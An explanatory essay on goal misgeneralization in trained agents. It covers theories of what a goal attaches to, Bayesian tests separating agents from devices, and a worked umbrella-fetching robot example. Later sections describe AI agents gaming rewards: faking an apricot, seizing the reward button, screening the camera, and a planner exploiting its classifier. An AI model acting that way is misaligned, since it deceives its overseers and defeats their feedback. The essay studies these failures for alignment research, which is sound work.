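A coin is still the same coin after someone moves it, paints it blue or covers it with a cloth. Objects therefore look like safer targets for a goal than places or colours, which suggests an argument for building agents that represent objects:

1. There is a fact about what an agent's goal attaches to.
2. An agent that represents objects will attach its goal to them.
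3. Objects keep their link to what the designer wants when places and appearances change.
4. Such an agent will therefore keep the intended goal after a distribution shift.

The fourth step rests on the other three, and each of those needs qualifying.

### What the frog snaps at

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and this usually gets it a meal. Philosophers have long argued about what the frog represents. Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't settle the question, because if the flies around a frog are reliably also the small, dark, moving things around it, snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other. Similarly, training in the maze with the yellow line couldn't settle whether the agent's goal was the corner, yellow things or lines.

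The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reviews several views of what the frog represents. Ruth Millikan argues that it represents food, because snapping helped its ancestors only when food was there. Karen Neander argues that it represents something small, dark and moving, because its visual system responds to those features and can't detect nutrients. David Papineau and Daniel Dennett accept that there may be no definite answer for an animal like a frog, and don't see this as a problem.

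*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises Fodor's objection while arguing that AI systems can also represent things. Millikan's and Neander's approaches seem to explain differently why the CoinRun agent runs past the coin. In training, running right was rewarded only because the coin was there. On Millikan's approach, the agent may therefore represent the coin and be wrong about where it is. On Neander's, it represents whatever its network responds to, which may not include the coin.

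Paul Pietroski's example of an imaginary animal, the kimu, shows how an experiment can help identify the target of a goal. Kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. Millikan's theory implies that their response to red represents the absence of predators. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would readily go there. The target of their goal is therefore red, judged by their behaviour. A designer can use this to predict what the kimu will do next, even if philosophers still disagree about what their response represents.

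A test can only distinguish between candidate goals that predict different behaviour in that test. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that piece or any piece, whether it would chase a replacement, and whether it would still go if it could only eat the cheese later. An experimenter can always add another condition like these to the description of a goal. Some differences between descriptions never matter. For example, no test or change of environment can separate a goal about figures with three straight sides from one about figures with three angles. The risky candidates are those that predict the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour when people use the agent.

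*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* takes the frog as a reason to reject premise 1. It argues that an AI learns many habits, each triggered by different situations, and that people call some of the resulting patterns "goals" even though no precise inner goal lies behind them. Even a system with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in any general way. The essay imagines a hospital planner in which a language model proposes plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough proposals to choose from, the planner might choose one in which the staff constantly clean the operating room and never operate.

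The maze network that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner fits this picture well. The essay adds that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is less reassuring for an agent facing a distribution shift, and the essay leaves open which habits would guide behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Premise 1 still holds in a weaker form, because there are facts about what an agent does in each test, even if describing them takes percentages and more than one target.

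### Agents, devices and lists of possible goals

Langosco and colleagues make this weaker premise more exact by calculating whether a path came from an agent or a "device". They adapted the calculation from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and goals. Newton's laws predict the curved path of a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two explanations are about equally simple. A mechanical description of a network that plays Go is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

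The method compares how probable an observed path is under each kind of explanation. If R is a possible reward function, d is a rule for choosing moves, and both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, then:

```
P(path | agent)  = sum over R of P(path | R) × prior(R)
P(path | device) = sum over d of P(path | d) × prior(d)

P(agent | path)  = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))
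```

In Orseau and colleagues' grid, a device chooses its next move from its last move and the kind of square in front of it. Four moves and six kinds of square make 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. There are only four goals, one for each coloured balloon. The device explanation spreads its probability over far more behaviours, so an efficient path to a balloon tends to favour the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues also let an agent switch goals, provided it seldom does so.

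Langosco and colleagues say that a policy has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. An observer can then work out which goals are likely:

```
P(R | path) is proportional to P(path | R) × prior(R)
```

Take the test maze with an empty top-right corner, a yellow gem and a red line. Suppose that an agent goes to its own target with probability 0.9 and to each of the other two places with probability 0.05. An observer starts out fairly sure that the agent seeks lines, then sees it go to the gem twice:

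| Possible goal | Before the test | After one visit to the gem | After two visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 80% | 29.6% | 2.4% |
| Yellow things | 10% | 66.7% | 97.3% |
| The corner | 10% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

Two visits are enough to overturn a strong initial belief. But if the observer splits "yellow things" into two hypotheses, yellow as people see it and brightness in the green channel, both predict every visit to the gem, so their relative probability stays at the observer's prior however many visits the agent makes. The observer needs a different test, such as offering the agent a green line, to distinguish them.

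The list of possible goals also limits what the method can find. Langosco and colleagues listed one reward function for each accessible square of their small grid, so their list had no entry for following an object from square to square. The balloons in Orseau and colleagues' grid never moved, so the red balloon was always on the same square. Both studies could distinguish agents from devices, but neither distinguished a goal about an object from a goal about a place.

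Another objection is that the result depends on the observer. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Dennett's view implies there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) observes that someone could credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, and argues that what counts as a meaningful goal depends on an arbitrary reference point. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

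This affects how we use the word "goal" more than it affects the tests. Observers with different priors and different lists of possible goals may describe the same agent differently, but they can still agree that it went to the gem.

### Representing objects is not enough

Premise 2 is false as a general claim. The Pong agent received a nearly perfect list of objects but still followed the wrong paddle. The robot policy π0.5 could locate the butter after it was moved, but its arm usually went to where the butter had been. When colour, shape and position were equally good cues for reward, the scale of the encoder's outputs determined which one the reward predictor used, even with a perfect slot.

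What an agent has already learned can also determine what its goal attaches to. Brown and Young's agents, for example, learned little about crosses because of an early attraction to red. More varied training moved goals towards objects in CoinRun and on a real robot arm, but those experiments changed the training data, not the architecture.

A better argument for premise 2 is based on simplicity. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about CoinRun and similar games, guesses that training tends to produce the goal that takes the fewest parameters to specify. It compares a network's possible settings to points in a three-dimensional space, where the settings that produce a simple goal form a plane because the goal fixes only one parameter. A more complicated goal that fixes two parameters leaves only a line, which training is less likely to find. If so, an agent that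 has to learn to identify objects for itself would tend to learn a simpler goal, such as "go right". When an encoder already supplies the objects, goals about them take far fewer parameters to specify, so they should become more common.

The same encoder also makes it easy to represent goals attached to the wrong objects, or to any single property it records. A reader of the post suggested that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than simplicity, and Brown and Young's later results give this some support.

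An agent that isn't given objects may not learn to represent them from reward alone. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) studies agents that see a sequence of symbols and try to steer a hidden machine into a particular state. The state depends only on the symbols so far, much as the ball's position in a shell game depends on where it started and on the swaps. The paper measures separately whether agents earn reward and whether they learn the hidden state. Agents trained with weak reinforcement learning scored no better than random play, and a probe could not read the state from their networks. A network trained to predict, without labels, recovered the state only as the observations became informative.

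### Which target survives which change

Suppose a robot has learned to fetch a folded red umbrella from the left of two hooks by a door. During training, a blue scarf hung on the right hook. The next table shows whether the robot brings what its user wants after various changes, depending on what its goal is attached to. "Chance" means two available things fit the goal equally well. "Memory" means the robot succeeds if it watched the change and remembers what it saw.

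| Change, and what the user wants | Left-hand hook | Red | Folded shape | Umbrellas in general | This umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relocation:** the umbrella and the scarf trade places | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Recolouring:** the umbrella is now blue and the scarf red | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **Reshaping:** the umbrella hangs open, and a blue walking stick replaces the scarf | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
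| **Hiding:** a curtain covers the left-hand hook | yes | no | no | memory | memory |
| **Picture:** a life-size photograph hangs on the left and the umbrella on the right | no | chance | chance | yes | yes |
| **Duplicate:** a copy hangs on the left and the original on the right, and the owner wants her own | no | chance | chance | chance | memory |
| **Replacement:** the original is gone, a copy hangs on the left, and any umbrella will do | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
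| **Wear:** the umbrella is torn, a sound blue one hangs on the right, and the user wants to stay dry | no | no | chance | chance | no |

The first five rows support premise 3. A goal about umbrellas, or about this umbrella, succeeds in all of them if the robot has a memory and can recognise an umbrella from an unfamiliar view. A goal about colour fails in at least two, as does a goal about shape. A goal about the left-hand hook does better than either when the umbrella is repainted, opened or covered. None of those changes moves the umbrella, so a place is a poor target only if things move.

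In the last three rows, the right target depends on what the user wants. The owner may care about her own umbrella because of its history, like the children who chose their original toy over the copy. A robot with a goal about umbrellas in general would bring her the right one only half the time. But if a visitor just wants an umbrella, a robot whose goal is about the original will ignore a good copy, or search the house for an umbrella that is no longer there.

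It is also hard to reward a goal about one individual object. A reward function that reads only the current image must give two identical umbrellas the same score. Abel and Ho describe a related general result. For some ways of dividing policies into good and bad, no reward that depends only on the latest state gives every good policy a higher value than every bad one. In the umbrella's case, the designer can solve the problem by adding to the state a record of which umbrella is which.

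Goals attached to a particular object and goals attached to a kind of object can both fail when the object wears out. The user wanted the umbrella to keep off the rain, and it no longer does. A robot whose goal is to fetch that particular umbrella will keep fetching it, and will do so more reliably the better it is at tracking the umbrella it trained with. A robot that seeks umbrellas in general may fetch it too. The goal would have to be to fetch whatever keeps the user dry, and the robot would need to check for holes. The same applies to a worn drill bit or a blunt knife.

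*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) traces this kind of mistake to how systems learn what people want. People tend to rate a situation highly when they expect good things to follow from it. A system that learns a reward function from those ratings may reward the situation for its own sake. For example, holding an umbrella would score well even if the umbrella was torn. The paper uses a simple example to show that the results can be very bad in some environments.

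An agent trained directly by reward can make a similar mistake about objects. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* describes a grid game in which apples earn points and shields protect the agent from monsters. Training episodes were short and had five monsters, so shields and apples were about equally important. In longer tests, the monsters eventually disappeared, but the agent went on collecting far more shields than it needed. The shields were the same kind of object, with the same colour and shape, but they were less useful once the monsters were gone.

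Sometimes an object is only loosely related to the reward from the start, as the expert partner was for the agent that learned to follow it. The agent kept the same goal when its partner changed, and did badly as a result. DeepMind (2022) reports that this failure was unintended and came out of earlier work on cultural transmission.

Training an agent on more varied objects can make its goal too broad. Brown and Young found that agents trained on more distinct features went on to pursue more objects. If a designer trained the robot with umbrellas of many colours and shapes to stop it relying on either, it might fetch walking sticks just as readily, unless some training episodes included a stick and gave no reward for fetching it.

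Premise 3 is therefore true of some changes and false of others. A goal attached to an object generalises well when the change affects only properties the designer doesn't care about. If the change affects the object's usefulness, or which individual the user needs, better tracking of the object doesn't help.

### The apricot and the picture of an apricot

The photograph on the hook raises a further problem, because a robot only receives sensor readings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses z for the state of the world, which the agent can't see directly, and x for the agent's observation, which is a noisy and incomplete function of z. A goal can be about z, such as the user holding an umbrella, or about x, such as the camera showing the user holding one.

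People usually care about z. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country the pictures don't show. The person may rate the two worlds about the same, even though they strongly prefer the world without the genocide.

*Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses the example of an agent that should put an apricot on a plate. A person watches the plate and presses a reward button when an apricot appears. At first, the agent can get the reward only by providing a real apricot. Later it may become able to make a fake with little effort, take control of the button, or put a screen in front of the camera. The agent's own abilities cause this distribution shift, whereas in the umbrella and scarf examples somebody moved the object.

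*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed that an agent should first infer a model of the world from everything it has seen and done, and then judge outcomes by the state of that model. Other researchers had argued that reward-seeking agents would use a "delusion box", a device that lets them alter their own observations. Hibbard gave his dogs as a counterexample. He couldn't see them but believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about their happiness. An illusion of happy dogs would have been no use to him, because it would have kept him from knowing how they were.

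If h is the history of observations and actions, his utility function is:

```
u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h) × u(h, z)
```

For the apricot, u(h, z) can be 1 if there is an apricot on the plate in state z, and 0 otherwise. The sum is then the agent's own probability that the apricot is there. With some invented numbers, the agent compares two plans:

| Plan | Probability that the camera shows an apricot | Probability that an apricot is on the plate |
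|---|---|---|
| Fetch a real apricot | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hold a picture in front of the camera | 1.0 | 0.05 |

An agent with a goal about the camera image chooses the picture, while one with a goal about the plate fetches the apricot, because its history includes putting the picture there. LeWorldModel's planner is like the first agent, because a convincing photograph of the goal would fully meet its objective.

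Others can still deceive Hibbard's agent, even though it has no reason to deceive itself. If somebody secretly puts the picture in front of the camera, the agent will assign a higher probability to the apricot being on the plate, and it may stop working towards its goal. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tests small systems with a falsified report and with a hidden observation, and defines success by the real state of the person receiving care.

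Hibbard supports his proposal with examples rather than a general proof. His agent also has to find the apricot in a model it has learned. The designer can describe an apricot in words or pictures, but the model may contain nothing that matches the description, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking for a match.

A description of the goal object may also match the wrong things. *Half-baked idea*, another forum post, asks how an AI that sees a room through a camera could come to care about the animals in the room rather than their images. It suggests describing animals as things that, among other properties, move continuously at certain speeds, and having the AI look for such things in its model of the world. But shapes on the camera's screen also move continuously. The post therefore suggests preferring the world model that contains the most things of this kind, since many of them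 never appear on camera. A commenter replied that the description might then match atoms or cells.

Slots have the same weakness, because a slot that follows a coherent patch of the image from frame to frame could be tracking either a coin or a film of a coin. Both would appear in the image to satisfy Spelke's principles of cohesion and continuity.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a problem that remains even when the agent has a good model and many labelled examples. Suppose people show it scenes and label the ones in which someone builds a bridge. They also include scenes in which a video of a bridge plays in front of the camera, and label these as failures. The agent could learn that the label means a bridge, or that it means one of the particular scenes that people recorded and labelled as bridges. The second interpretation fits the examples at least as well, and no further example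 can rule it out, because people label each new example too.

The essay's tentative solution is to have people judge the agent's hypotheses as well as its examples. For instance, they could classify imaginary scenes in worlds where nobody is labelling anything. This would require the agent to explain its model in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

In the umbrella example, a robot that brings back the photograph may want anything that looks like an umbrella to its camera, or it may want an umbrella and have mistaken the photograph for one. A simpler experiment can separate these explanations. The experimenter can let the robot handle the photograph and see it edge-on, check that it can now tell the photograph from an umbrella, and offer the same choice again. If its goal is about umbrellas, the robot should leave the photograph on the hook.
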